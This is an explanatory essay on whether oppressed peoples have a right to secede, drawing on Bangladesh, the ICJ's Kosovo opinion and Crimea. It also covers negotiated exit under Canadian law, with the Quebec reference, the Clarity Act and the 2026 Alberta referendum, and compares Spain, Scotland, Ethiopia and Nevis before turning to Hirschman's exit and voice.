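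The Bengalis of East Pakistan met the conditions about as well as any people could. They had their own language and territory, they had won a national election but were not allowed to form the government, and the army had answered their demand for autonomy with mass killing. Their leaders had also tried elections and negotiation before declaring independence. If any people inside an independent state has a right to leave, the Bengalis did, even on a strict version of the doctrine.

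But other governments did not act as though the Bengalis were exercising a right. Only India and Bhutan had recognised Bangladesh before the Pakistani army in the east surrendered to Indian and Bengali forces on 16 December 1971. On 7 December the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 to call for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops, without mentioning Bengali self-determination. Most governments recognised the new state in the first months of 1972, when Pakistan had no realistic prospect of regaining the territory. China vetoed Bangladesh's admission to the UN that August, and it became a member only in September 1974, after Pakistan had recognised it.

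This sequence fits what lawyers call effectivity, in which actual control of a territory may later gain legal recognition. James Crawford, whose survey of secession helped the federal side in the Quebec case, concluded that the UN had treated Bangladesh as an accomplished fact. On that reading, governments in 1972 accepted the result of a war without deciding whether the Bengalis had a right to form a state.

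Effective control of territory does not fully explain why governments recognised Bangladesh. Northern Cyprus has also governed its territory for decades after a foreign army intervened, and only Turkey recognises it. Governments normally refuse to recognise a state created by an invasion, yet they soon recognised Bangladesh despite India's part in creating it. The Pakistani army's crimes and the stolen election were probably the reason. The example therefore suggests that oppression makes governments more willing to recognise a secession, but not that oppressed peoples have a right to secede that governments must respect.

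Other oppressed peoples have received much less support than Bangladesh did. After massacres of Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966, the country's eastern region seceded as Biafra in 1967. Five states recognised it, the Organisation of African Unity supported Nigeria's unity, and Biafra surrendered in January 1970. Biafra's claim differed from Bangladesh's in several ways. For example, Biafra included large minorities who had not asked to join it. Its defeat must also have made recognition pointless. But if governments had believed in a legal right to secede, more of them would probably have asked whether Biafra had it.

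### The question the Court chose to answer about Kosovo

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had a chance to settle the question in 2010. Serbia had revoked Kosovo's autonomy, and after the war of 1998–99 the UN governed the province, whose population was mostly Albanian. Serbian and Kosovar delegations negotiated over its future status in 2006 and 2007. The UN's envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, reported in March 2007 that the talks could not produce an agreement and that supervised independence was the only viable option. A further round led by European, Russian and American diplomats also failed. On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's assembly declared independence, while the ten Serb members and one from the Gorani minority stayed away.

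Serbia persuaded the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), the judges concluded by ten votes to four that the declaration had not violated international law. They read the question narrowly, asking only whether a rule prohibited the declaration, and not whether Kosovo had a right to make it, whether Kosovo was a state, or whether other governments had recognised it lawfully. They observed that an act can comply with international law without being the exercise of a right.

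The rest of the reasoning on general international law was short:

- Governments had often opposed declarations of independence since the eighteenth century, but their practice as a whole did not treat the making of a declaration as illegal.
- Some participants argued that territorial integrity implied a ban. The judges cited the UN Charter, the Friendly Relations Declaration and the Helsinki Final Act, and concluded that the principle was "confined to the sphere of relations between States".
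- The Security Council had condemned declarations in Southern Rhodesia, northern Cyprus and the Bosnian Serb republic. The judges attributed the illegality in those cases to unlawful force or other grave violations of international law, and not to the declarations' being unilateral.

The second point helps a secessionist less than it appears to. If territorial integrity restrains only other states, the assembly members in Pristina did not breach it by declaring independence, but a foreign government could breach it by sending troops to help them. Olivier Corten argues in *Territorial Integrity Narrowly Interpreted* (2011) that the same paragraph of the Court's opinion amounts to a rejection of remedial secession, at least in one form. There is some logic in this, because a people not bound by territorial integrity needs no exception from it. But the Court's later paragraphs make it hard to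 conclude that the judges rejected the whole doctrine.

In paragraphs 82 and 83 of the Kosovo opinion, the ICJ judges noted that participants held "radically different views" on whether part of a state's population may ever separate from it, except in cases of colonial rule or foreign domination. The participants disagreed about whether a right of remedial secession exists, what circumstances would trigger it, and whether those circumstances were present in Kosovo. The judges found it unnecessary to resolve these disagreements because the question, as they read it, did not cover a right to separate.

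To decide whether Kosovo had a right to leave, the judges would have had to say whether past oppression is enough to create one. Serbian forces had expelled hundreds of thousands of Albanians in 1999, and few peoples could document failed negotiations so thoroughly. But by 2008 Serbia had not governed Kosovo for almost nine years, Slobodan Milošević had fallen from power, and his successors were offering autonomy.

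### How states and judges divided

Thirty-six states sent the Court written statements. Meester (2016) counts eleven whose submissions supported remedial secession, including Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Switzerland. Serbia, China and Cyprus denied that such a right exists outside colonial rule and foreign occupation. The United States, Britain and France had all recognised Kosovo, but they argued mainly that international law did not prohibit its declaration of independence, so they avoided endorsing a right that separatists elsewhere could use.

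Eleven governments supported the doctrine, more than had ever done so before. Meester notes that before the Kosovo case, the lack of state practice had kept it largely within academic circles. But the Court recorded that almost every participant who relied on the doctrine did so only as a secondary argument. Lawyers add such arguments in case the main one fails, so they are weaker evidence of what a government believes the law to be.

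Several judges thought the Court had avoided the real issue. One of them, Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia, agreed with the result but regretted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2010) that the Court had not examined whether Kosovo had a right to external self-determination. In his account, an ethnically or racially distinct group has no right to its own state merely because all its members want one. Its claim may become legitimate if the existing state discriminates against it, persecutes it, and denies it autonomy and access to government. Even then, the group must first exhaust every possible means of achieving internal self-determination. He suggested that a Security Council decision to intervene could be further evidence that the situation is exceptional. He did not say whether Kosovo met his criteria.

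Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade of Brazil (2010), in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Sep. Op. Cançado Trindade)*, argued that a government which commits grave and systematic abuses no longer represents its victims, and so loses the protection of the safeguard clause. He concluded that the Kosovo Albanians had become entitled to self-determination, and thought it mattered little whether this was called remedial. His demanding reading of "representing" is attractive, since officials who order a massacre surely do not represent the people massacred. But he does not explain why Serbia's loss of that protection gives the Albanians a right.

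In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (2010), Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone warned that the Court had written an instruction manual for secessionist groups, and held that international law prohibited Kosovo's secession without Serbia's consent. To show that territorial integrity prevails over self-determination, he quoted the safeguard clause but put a full stop after "sovereign and independent States", leaving out the condition about equal rights and representative government. Someone who read only his version would not know that the clause contains language the other side could rely on. Yusuf and Cançado Trindade quoted the clause in full.

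Bruno Simma of Germany voted with the majority but objected to its method. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he argued that the Court had assumed that whatever international law does not prohibit is lawful, when the law might instead be deliberately silent or merely tolerate an act. In a passage quoted in the legal blog post *Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010), he called for a deeper analysis of whether self-determination or remedial secession might "permit or warrant" independence for certain peoples. His idea of toleration describes Bangladesh rather well, since other governments accepted its secession without declaring that the Bengalis had been entitled to it.

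### Russia's argument for Crimea

*Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo* observes that many people took the Court to have endorsed Kosovo's independence and set a precedent. The judges had expressly avoided doing either. Four years later, the Russian government used that impression to justify annexing Crimea. Crimea's parliament cited the Kosovo opinion when it declared independence from Ukraine on 11 March 2014. On 18 March, two days after a hurried referendum, President Vladimir Putin quoted the opinion in a speech announcing that Crimea would join Russia. He also claimed that Russian speakers there faced repression by the new authorities in Kyiv, who had taken power in February after President Viktor Yanukovych fled.

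Russia had taken a much stricter view in the Kosovo proceedings. In its 2009 written statement, it argued that secession outside the colonial context should be limited to truly extreme circumstances, such as an outright armed attack by the state that threatened the people's existence. Russia denied that Kosovo had met this standard in 2008. Crimea fell far short of it in 2014. It had its own parliament and government within Ukraine, and its voters elected members of the national parliament. Ukrainian legislators had voted to repeal a law protecting Russian as a regional language, but the acting president did not sign the repeal. Less than a month passed between the change of government and the annexation, so Crimeans could not plausibly claim to have exhausted other remedies.

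The Kosovo opinion also counts against Russia's argument about Crimea. The judges said that a declaration of independence is illegal when it is connected with the unlawful use of force, and Russian soldiers had taken control of Crimea before the referendum. On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and declared the referendum invalid, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions.

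Some Western governments preferred to answer that Kosovo was a unique case and so could not be a precedent. This was a poor reply, since every case is unique in some respect and Russia could claim the same for Crimea. They could have compared the two cases on the ordinary conditions of remedial secession, which would have shown how weak the Russian claim was. But a government that relied on those conditions against Russia would have had to admit that they might one day support a claim by a people within its own borders.

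### Whether the right exists in current law

Supporters of a right to leave rely on the condition in the safeguard clause, the remarks of several tribunals and judges, and the eleven submissions. They also make an argument from principle, which attracted the Canadian judges, that a people limited to internal self-determination needs another way to exercise self-determination if its state blocks that one.

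The supporters do not agree on the rule, however, as their thresholds show:

| Source | What must have happened to the people |
|---|---|
| League of Nations rapporteurs, 1921 | The state will not or cannot give effective guarantees of the people's character |
| *Loizidou v. Turkey*, concurring opinion, 1996 | Flagrant and consistent violations of rights, or no fair representation |
| African Commission in the Cameroon case, 2009 | Grave violations together with denial of participation |
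| Russia's statement on Kosovo, 2009 | Extreme circumstances, such as an armed attack threatening its existence |
| Yusuf, 2010 | Discrimination, persecution and denial of autonomy and access, with all remedies exhausted |

A linguistic minority that a government peacefully bars from office might qualify under the first two and would fail under the others. A customary right can have uncertain limits, and lawyers disagree about the limits of self-defence but still accept that it is a right. But states regularly exercise self-defence and defend it as a right, while remedial secession has two serious examples in half a century, Bangladesh and Kosovo, and the governments that recognised them mostly gave other reasons.

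Scholars who doubt that such a right exists draw different conclusions. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*, Theodore Christakis argues that international law disfavours secession and presumes against its success, rather than being neutral as the Court implied. Recognition practice supports him, because governments are usually much more sceptical of a breakaway province than of a former colony. Hrnjaz (2020) finds that the Kosovo case did not lead states to change the formal sources of law, but thinks it could still change how they make decisions about secession. Since its Kosovo opinion, the ICJ has given opinions on self-determination in the Chagos Islands (2019) and the occupied Palestinian territory (2024), but these concerned colonial rule and foreign occupation, so the Court did not have to return to the question of a right to secede.

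On this evidence, a people oppressed by its state does not yet have a right to secede under customary international law. The law does not forbid it to try, and grave oppression weakens the case against recognising the new state. In practice, the doctrine is mainly a reason other governments can cite for accepting a secession. This helps a people with powerful allies, but others cannot rely on it because no government has a duty to act on it.

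### Who decides that a people has been shut out

Even if states agreed on the conditions for a right to leave, someone would have to decide whether a particular people met them. The state has an interest in denying oppression and a separatist movement in alleging it, but no international body has standing authority to hear both sides and give a binding answer.

Each body that might decide whether a people has a right to leave is limited in some way. Only states can be parties to a case before the ICJ, and only the UN's organs and certain agencies can ask it for advice, so the Kosovo Albanians could not have put their own question to it. The Human Rights Committee does not hear complaints about self-determination. The African Commission does, but it can only issue recommendations. The Security Council can make binding decisions, and Yusuf gave it and the General Assembly an important part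 in deciding when internal remedies have failed. But the Council's members could not agree on Kosovo, and in 2007 the sponsors of a draft resolution based on Ahtisaari's plan withdrew it because it would not have passed.

The League of Nations' rapporteurs proposed that the Ålanders should be able to complain directly to the League's Council if Finland broke its guarantees, and that both sides could go to the international court if mediation failed. Åland obtained a route of appeal to the League, but the League ceased to exist in 1946. Spiliopoulou (2025) writes that the UN neither took over the League's role as guarantor nor rejected the guarantees, which she calls "frozen". The Ålanders therefore had better access to an outside judge in 1922 than most peoples have today, although losing it has mattered little because Finland has behaved well.

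Without a judge, each government decides for itself whether to recognise the new state, and its alliances and any separatist problems of its own can influence that decision. Spain, which faces an independence movement in Catalonia, does not recognise Kosovo, although most other EU and NATO members do. Recognition also tends to come after the oppressed people has won or lost the fighting, so a people that most needs protection cannot count on it in time. Peoples whose treatment is bad but not yet extreme face another danger. If foreign governments respond only to atrocities, a separatist leader may gain by provoking atrocities, and negotiators who obtain modest concessions may appear to be weakening the case for independence.

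Kosovo's status is still disputed. The United States and Germany have recognized it as a state since February 2008, while Russia and China regard it as part of Serbia and can veto its admission to the UN.

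## Leaving by negotiation: Quebec, Alberta and other constitutions

Governments still disagree about Kosovo largely because Serbia never consented to its independence. By contrast, Czech and Slovak leaders agreed in 1992 to divide Czechoslovakia, and other governments soon recognised both new states. A people that can get its state's consent does not need remedial secession, but few states have a rule that obliges them even to discuss a departure. Canada acquired one in 1998, when its Supreme Court held that a clear vote for independence in Quebec would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. The same opinion denied Quebec a right under international law to leave unilaterally.

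### How the judges derived a duty to negotiate

Canada's constitution neither authorises nor prohibits secession. The judges reasoned that a province's departure would change how Canadian territory is governed, so it would require a constitutional amendment. They then derived the duty in four steps:

1. Each government in the federation has a right to propose constitutional amendments.
2. This right implies a duty on the others to discuss any legitimate proposal.
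3. A referendum has no legal effect by itself, but a clear majority on a clear question would make a province's proposal to secede legitimate.
4. The federal government and the other provinces would then have to negotiate constitutional changes in response.

The federal government had asked only whether Quebec could leave unilaterally, and the constitution's text contains no duty to negotiate secession, so critics can fairly say that the judges invented one. But if the judges had only answered "no", Quebecers would not have known what they could lawfully do after winning a referendum. The duty also gave each side something to welcome. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien stressed that Quebec could not leave unilaterally, while Quebec's premier, Lucien Bouchard, stressed that Canada would have to negotiate.

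The judges based the duty to negotiate on federalism and democracy, not self-determination, so a province's voters can trigger it without being a people. Alberta therefore has the same standing as Quebec. The Crees of northern Quebec have a much better claim to be a people than Albertans do, but they have no province, and the opinion does not oblige other governments to negotiate in response to a Cree vote. The Crees held their own referendum a few days before Quebec's in October 1995, and more than 96 per cent of those who voted opposed leaving Canada with Quebec.

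### Neither side may dictate the result

Some supporters of independence believed that a Yes vote would settle whether Quebec was leaving, so the talks would cover only the practical details. The judges rejected this because a party that can dictate the outcome is not negotiating. They also doubted that anyone could separate the goal from the details. A voter might support independence if Quebec took on a small share of the national debt and oppose it if the share were twice as large.

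The judges also rejected the opposite position, that the rest of Canada could ignore the vote because the constitution contains no right to secede. They held that the constitutional order could not "remain indifferent" to a clear majority of Quebecers who no longer wanted to stay. Ignoring them would mean that other constitutional principles always outweighed democracy.

The talks would therefore be between representatives of two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, and neither could overrule the other. Labour law in many countries similarly requires employers to bargain in good faith with a union but does not require them to accept its terms.

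Four constitutional principles would govern how the parties behaved:

- Democracy gives weight to the vote in Quebec, but also to voters in the other provinces, whose governments need not accept whatever Quebec wants.
- Federalism makes every province a party to the talks, so Ottawa and Quebec could not settle everything between themselves.
- Constitutionalism and the rule of law require the process to end in an amendment. The judges argued that the rules on amendment do not frustrate a provincial majority, but define which majorities have to agree.
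- The protection of minorities obliges negotiators to consider people who rely on Canada's constitution for their rights, such as English speakers in Quebec and Indigenous peoples.

The judges did not rank these principles, which would conflict in real talks. Quebec's negotiators could cite democracy to justify taking the whole province out of Canada, while the Crees could cite the protection of minorities to justify keeping their lands in it. The judges noted that the parties had raised the issue of boundaries, but did not decide whether Quebec would keep its existing ones.

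### If the talks fail

The judges accepted that talks could reach an impasse even if everyone behaved properly, but they declined to speculate about what would happen then or to decide which procedure for amending the constitution would apply. Under the 1982 rules, many amendments need the consent of the federal parliament and of seven of the ten provinces with at least half their total population, but some need the consent of all ten. If secession requires unanimity, Prince Edward Island, with fewer than 200,000 people, could block an agreement that every other government had accepted. Similarly, the Meech Lake Accord failed in 1990 because two provinces did not ratify it.

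The duty to negotiate is legally binding, but the judges said that courts would not supervise the political side of the talks. Courts would lack some of the information available to the negotiators, and they have no legal test for distinguishing a firm defence of one's own interests from disregard for someone else's. The judges left elected politicians, and ultimately voters, to decide whether a government had met its obligation.

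The federal government could attend every meeting, reject every proposal and insist that it was negotiating in good faith, and Quebec probably could not get a court to rule otherwise. From Quebec's point of view, this is a serious weakness. The judges answered that if a government broke its duty to negotiate, other states could hold that against it when deciding whether to recognise Quebec.

### What success can and cannot make lawful

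Joli-Coeur, the lawyer who argued for secession, had relied on effectivity, predicting that other states would recognise Quebec once it controlled its territory. The judges agreed that Quebec might have the power to secede in this way, in breach of the constitution, but denied that this gave it a right to do so. They said that treating the possibility of success as a legal rule would mean that "the law may be broken as long as it can be broken successfully". They compared Quebec to a squatter, who may eventually become the owner of land if the true owner does nothing, but who still had no right to move in.

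If Quebec declared independence unilaterally, a Quebec official who stopped sending federal taxes to Ottawa the next day would be breaking Canadian law, and recognition by foreign governments two years later would not change that.

Foreign governments can indirectly judge how each side has behaved when they decide whether to recognise a new state. The judges expected other states to be more willing to recognise Quebec if it had negotiated properly and met with unreasonable refusal, and less willing if it had skipped the talks. That would give both sides a reason to negotiate seriously. Kosovo offers some support for the judges' expectation, because governments that recognised it pointed to the failure of the long talks with Serbia. But foreign governments also have their own interests. A government that wanted a weaker Canada could recognise Quebec even if Quebec had refused to negotiate,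 and one with a separatist region might refuse recognition however well Quebec had behaved.

### Two parliaments define a clear result

The judges left "political actors" to decide what counts as a clear majority on a clear question, but did not specify which actors. In 2000 the federal parliament and Quebec's legislature each passed a law on the subject.

Under the federal Clarity Act, the House of Commons judges whether a referendum obliges the federal government to negotiate a province's secession. Within 30 days after a province publishes its referendum question, the House must decide whether the question is clear. A question fails if it asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or if it obscures the choice by combining secession with something else, such as an economic partnership with Canada. If the province then votes to leave, the House decides whether the majority was clear, considering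 its size, the turnout and any other circumstances it finds relevant. The federal government may not negotiate unless the House finds that both the question and the majority were clear. Even then, no minister may propose a constitutional amendment for secession until the negotiators have dealt with debts and assets, borders, Indigenous peoples' claims and minority rights.

Neither of Quebec's past referendums would have passed the test for a clear question. In 1980 the provincial government asked for a mandate to negotiate, and in 1995 it combined sovereignty with an offer of partnership. The federal government had reason to worry about such wording, since a voter could vote Yes hoping for better terms inside Canada.

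The Act's provision on majorities is harder to defend. It sets no percentage, so the House can decide what majority is enough after seeing the result. The House also represents one side in the dispute. When Parliament passed the Act, Quebec held 75 of the 301 seats, so members from the rest of Canada could have rejected a Quebec vote even if every Quebec member had accepted it. Supporters of the Act can reply that the Court described clarity in qualitative terms, but governments can still agree on a number in advance. Before Montenegro voted in 2006 on leaving its union with Serbia, the European Union insisted on a threshold of 55 per cent. The Yes side won 55.5 per cent, and Serbia recognised the new state within weeks.

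Quebec's legislature replied to the Clarity Act with a law usually known as Bill 99. It asserts that the Quebec people alone decides how to exercise its right to choose Quebec's political and legal status, and that no other parliament may constrain this choice. In a referendum under Quebec's own legislation, the side with 50 per cent of the valid votes plus one wins.

A Yes vote of 52 per cent would therefore win under Quebec's law, but the House of Commons could decide that the result created no duty to negotiate. Quebec nationalists find it unfair that Yes might need more than a bare majority when that was enough for No in 1995. The usual reply is that a province can vote again after a No vote but can rarely return after becoming independent. This is a good argument for requiring a larger majority for Yes, but it does not establish how large that majority should be.

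Keith Henderson, an English-rights politician who had also taken part in the 1998 case, challenged Bill 99 in 2001. A Quebec trial judge upheld it in 2018, as did the province's Court of Appeal in 2021. The courts found the law valid by reading it narrowly, as a statement of Quebec's rights within the constitution, without giving the Quebec government any power to secede unilaterally. Both laws therefore remain in force, and Canadians will not know which threshold prevails unless Quebecers vote Yes by a small margin.

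### Quebec's new government

The Parti Québécois, which favours independence, returned to power after an election on 5 October 2026. It won 59 seats, according to Global News' *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in and unveil cabinet*. That left it five short of a majority in the 127-seat legislature, so it needs support from other parties to govern. Its leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, had pledged during the campaign to hold a referendum even with a minority. After the election he gave it lower priority than homelessness and the cost of living, as Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority* reports.

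He has not dropped the promise. In his inaugural speech on 2 December he said that Quebecers would get to decide their future, and he has ruled out a vote before Donald Trump leaves office in 2029, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa* (2026). To hold a referendum after that, his minority government would have to survive for more than two years and win votes from other parties to get the question through the legislature.

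He would then have to win the referendum. The Associated Press' *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election* (2026) quotes the political scientist Daniel Béland, who puts support for independence at about 30 per cent and attributes the party's victory to a vote divided among several parties. A poll taken after the election suggests that the pledge may have cost the party its majority (Global News, *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority*). With support for independence so far below half, the disagreement over thresholds matters little for now.

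St-Pierre Plamondon also said in his speech that 200 other peoples had chosen to be free and had never regretted it. Many of the states he presumably had in mind were once colonies, and international law gave their peoples a right to independence that Quebecers lack.

### First Nations and the Alberta petition

Alberta, a province in western Canada, had not voted on separation before 2026. Its Citizen Initiative Act lets voters force a referendum by petition, and in July 2025 the separatist Mitch Sylvestre applied to start a petition on independence. At that time a petition could not violate certain parts of the constitution, including those that protect individual rights and Indigenous treaty rights. On 5 December 2025 a judge, Colin Feasby, ruled that secession as Sylvestre proposed it would violate both.

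Within a week Alberta had a new law that removed this requirement, and Sylvestre applied again with almost the same question. The province's chief electoral officer issued the petition in January 2026. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation and three Blackfoot nations went to court, and on 13 May another judge, Shaina Leonard, quashed the officer's decision. Bankes (2026), in *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?*, sets out her three reasons:

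- The officer had relied on a rule that let people with pending applications start again, although he had already rejected Sylvestre's first application.
- He had not considered what Feasby's ruling meant for the new petition.
- Alberta's government had not consulted the First Nations, as it had to do before taking a step that could harm their treaty rights.

The First Nations concerned made their treaties with the Crown before Alberta became a province in 1905. Mandell Pinder's *Alberta Court Quashes Referendum Proposal* reports that Leonard thought it common sense that secession would affect those treaties. The duty to consult requires the government to hear First Nations and, where necessary, accommodate their rights before it acts, but it does not give them a veto.

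Leonard placed this duty at the start of the process partly because of the Supreme Court's 1998 opinion. JURIST's *Alberta judge quashes separation petition for violating First Nations right to consult* explains that she regarded the decision to issue the petition as the First Nations' last opportunity for a legal challenge, since the Court had treated referendums and constitutional negotiations as political. The Court's refusal to supervise the talks gave opponents of secession a reason to sue before anyone had voted.

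Her reading of the 1998 opinion may be too strict. The Supreme Court declined to supervise the political aspects of negotiation, but only those, and it wrote that legal rights still have remedies. A First Nation whose treaty rights were at risk might well get a hearing later. But by then a majority might have voted to leave, and a court would find it much harder to stop the process.

Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, called the ruling anti-democratic, and both her government and Sylvestre appealed. Farrell (2026) reports in *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition* that an appeal judge, Alice Woolley, was uneasy about parts of the ruling, especially Leonard's interpretation of the new law. On 29 June an appeal court judge allowed officials to check the signatures but kept the later steps on hold. The officials verified 222,597 signatures, more than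 the 177,732 the petition needed, according to Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026). The appeal was still pending when Elections Alberta published the count on 24 July.

### Alberta votes on whether to hold a vote

By then Smith's government had put its own question on the ballot. Bankes had warned that First Nations could probably raise the same objections to such a question, but the vote went ahead on 19 October.

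Albertans did not vote directly on independence. One option was for Alberta to remain a province. The other was for its government to "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution" for a binding referendum on separation, according to Elections Alberta's *Important Referendum Information* (2026). The official count appears in Lavallee-Koenig (2026), *Alberta referendum official results*:

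| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remain a province of Canada | 1,556,316 | 74.9% |
| Begin the process towards a binding referendum | 520,233 | 25.1% |

Turnout was 70.4 per cent. Even in the district of Drayton Valley–Devon, where the result was much closer, 54.8 per cent voted to remain. Smith had campaigned for Alberta to stay, as CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026) reports.

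A win for the other option would not have triggered the duty to negotiate secession, because voters would have asked for another referendum and the Supreme Court required a clear decision to leave. The wording would almost certainly have failed the Clarity Act too, since even a request for a mandate to negotiate fails it. A "binding" referendum could bind Alberta's own government to act on the result, but it could not bind Ottawa or the other provinces to accept independence.

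A poll from May shows that the wording affected people's answers. Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) describes an online survey of 800 Albertans, who answered both the official question and a simpler one about leaving or staying:

| Question | Stay | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Official question | 60% | 35% for starting the process |
| Simple question | 67% | 30% for leaving |

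Some people were willing to start the process but did not want Alberta to leave. They may have wanted to put pressure on Ottawa, or thought that the public deserved a proper vote. Others may have misunderstood the official question, which 51 per cent found confusing. A government that treated every vote for the process as a vote for independence would have overstated support for leaving. The Clarity Act's rule on questions is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

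Wording probably did not decide the result, though. Support for staying differed by seven points between the two versions of the poll question, while the remain option won by almost fifty points. Its share in October was also higher than in either version of the poll, so opinion or turnout must have shifted during the campaign, unless the poll's error was larger than its sample size suggests.

### Spain, Scotland, Ethiopia and Nevis

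Spain's constitution declares the nation indissoluble. In 2014 its Constitutional Court relied on the Canadian opinion in holding that Catalonia could not call a referendum on self-determination unilaterally. The court did not adopt the Canadian duty to negotiate secession, but it accepted that Catalans could campaign for independence and that any part of the constitution could be amended. It also said the national parliament would have to consider a formal proposal from the Catalan parliament. An amendment to permit secession would need a two-thirds vote in both national chambers, a general election, a two-thirds vote in both new chambers, and then a referendum of all Spaniards. Catalans make up about a sixth of Spain's population, so voters in the rest of the country would decide the result.

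In Britain, the national parliament controls whether an independence referendum can be held. Scots voted on independence in 2014 because the British government agreed to it and Westminster temporarily gave Scotland's parliament the power to hold the referendum. About 55 per cent voted No. After later British governments refused another vote, Scotland's chief law officer asked the UK Supreme Court whether the Scottish Parliament could legislate for one without Westminster's consent. In November 2022 the judges unanimously held that it could not, even if the referendum was only advisory, because the vote would concern the union and Westminster's sovereignty, which are outside the Scottish Parliament's powers. The Scottish National Party relied on self-determination, but the judges rejected that argument, citing the 1998 Canadian opinion, because Scots were neither a colonial people nor an oppressed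 one.

Quebec and Alberta can hold a referendum on independence whenever their governments choose, while Scotland needs Westminster's permission to hold one. Once Westminster agrees to independence, however, an ordinary act of parliament is enough, and no English county or Welsh institution has a veto like the one a Canadian province might have.

Article 39 of Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an unconditional right to self-determination, including secession, so a people does not have to show that it has been oppressed. Two thirds of the people's legislative council must first approve a demand to secede. The federal government must then organise a referendum within three years and, if a simple majority votes to leave, hand over its powers.

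No people has left Ethiopia under this article. For more than two decades after 1995 the ruling coalition and its allies controlled the regional governments, so no council was likely to demand secession against the coalition's wishes. Tigray's leaders fought the federal government from 2020 to 2022 without completing the procedure. The federal government can also block the procedure by failing to organise the referendum.

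Nevis, the smaller island in the Caribbean federation of Saint Kitts and Nevis, nearly left under a similar rule. Under the federation's 1983 constitution, Nevis's assembly can take the island out if two thirds of its elected members agree and two thirds of voters then approve in a referendum. The government must also publish detailed proposals for Nevis's future constitution at least six months before the referendum. On 10 August 1998, ten days before the Canadian judges gave their opinion, 2,427 islanders voted to leave and 1,498 to stay. The Yes vote was 61.8 per cent, 190 votes short of two thirds, so Nevis remained in the federation.

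By the amount of exit they promise and the control they give the departing territory, the five rules rank as follows, from most to least:

| Rule | What a territory can obtain | Who can lawfully stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Independence by a simple majority | Its own council or voters |
| Nevis | Independence by a two-thirds majority | Its own assembly, or just over a third of its voters |
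| Canada | Negotiations after a clear vote | The other governments, if the parties cannot agree |
| Scotland | A referendum, if Westminster permits one | The UK parliament |
| Spain | Consideration of a proposed amendment | The national parliament or Spain's voters |

The most important division in this ranking is between Nevis and Canada. In Nevis and the cases ranked above it, the territory's own people decide whether to leave, while in Canada and the cases below it they need the consent of others. Canada ranks above Britain because a province can bring secession up for negotiation without permission. But a territory whose central government was willing to let it go might well prefer the British rule, which requires fewer governments to agree.

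The ranking would change if it measured how likely a territory is to leave in practice. Ethiopia offers the strongest right, but a people relying on it would need a federal government willing to obey the constitution. Nevis had a weaker right but a workable procedure, and only its own voters could block secession. Scots had no right to leave in 2014, but Britain's government had promised to respect the referendum result, so a simple majority would probably have made Scotland independent. Some constitutional theorists oppose any clause allowing secession because a region can use the threat of leaving to extract concessions.

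## Whether a voice counts without the power to leave

The threat of leaving can also make a central government listen. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), divided people's responses to a disappointing organisation into exit, which means leaving it, and voice, which means staying and pressing it to improve. He argued that the option to exit can strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could leave. But it can also weaken voice. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality and would have complained tend to go first.

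Hirschman's example of this loss was the Nigerian railways. Shippers who disliked the service switched to lorries, and because the government covered the railways' deficits, the managers had little reason to win them back. The railways lost their most demanding customers, and the service stayed poor.

### What changes when a whole people leaves

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, noted that his concept of exit could cover secession but limited his analysis to people who physically move away. His point about threats applies fairly directly to whole peoples, since a government that could lose territory and taxes has a reason to offer better terms.

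His point about losing the complainers mostly does not apply to secession. If Quebec became independent, its critics of Ottawa would leave with the people they speak for. French speakers in Ontario and New Brunswick would be worse off, because they would lose the millions of Quebec voters who help them defend federal services in French. Easy secession could also weaken voice inside a region if its politicians put all their effort into independence instead of trying to reform the government they share.

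Hirschman thought that having nowhere to go can make people speak up more. In a small country, owners of capital can resist a tax by moving their money abroad. In the largest countries, they feel they have no better place to move it, so they try harder to influence public opinion and policy and are more likely to make concessions. Hirschman had at first treated speaking up as a burden for those who do it, but the American protests of 1970 after the invasion of Cambodia reminded him that people can value protest for its own sake.

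A people that cannot leave can therefore still have a voice, but wealthy capitalists have means of influence that most peoples lack. Without exit, a people needs another way to affect what the government does, such as votes that a governing party needs, a strike, a veto or a court. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later review of how political scientists have used Hirschman's ideas, argues that many in the field now overrate exit and neglect voice, the more direct way for citizens to influence a state.

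### Dividing 100

A simple bargaining example shows how much the power to leave can be worth. Suppose a region and the central government produce 100 units of value by cooperating. Each has a fallback, the value it would have without an agreement. If they agree, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after subtracting both fallbacks from 100.

| Situation | Region's fallback | Centre's fallback | Left to divide | Region gets | Centre gets |
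|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region can leave | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| It cannot leave, and the centre can impose terms | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| It can leave only as a last resort | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| It can leave, and the centre would be badly hurt | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

If the region cannot leave, it gets 25, which is less than the 30 it would have on its own. It still gains from taking part in the bargaining, because the centre could otherwise have imposed terms worth only 10.

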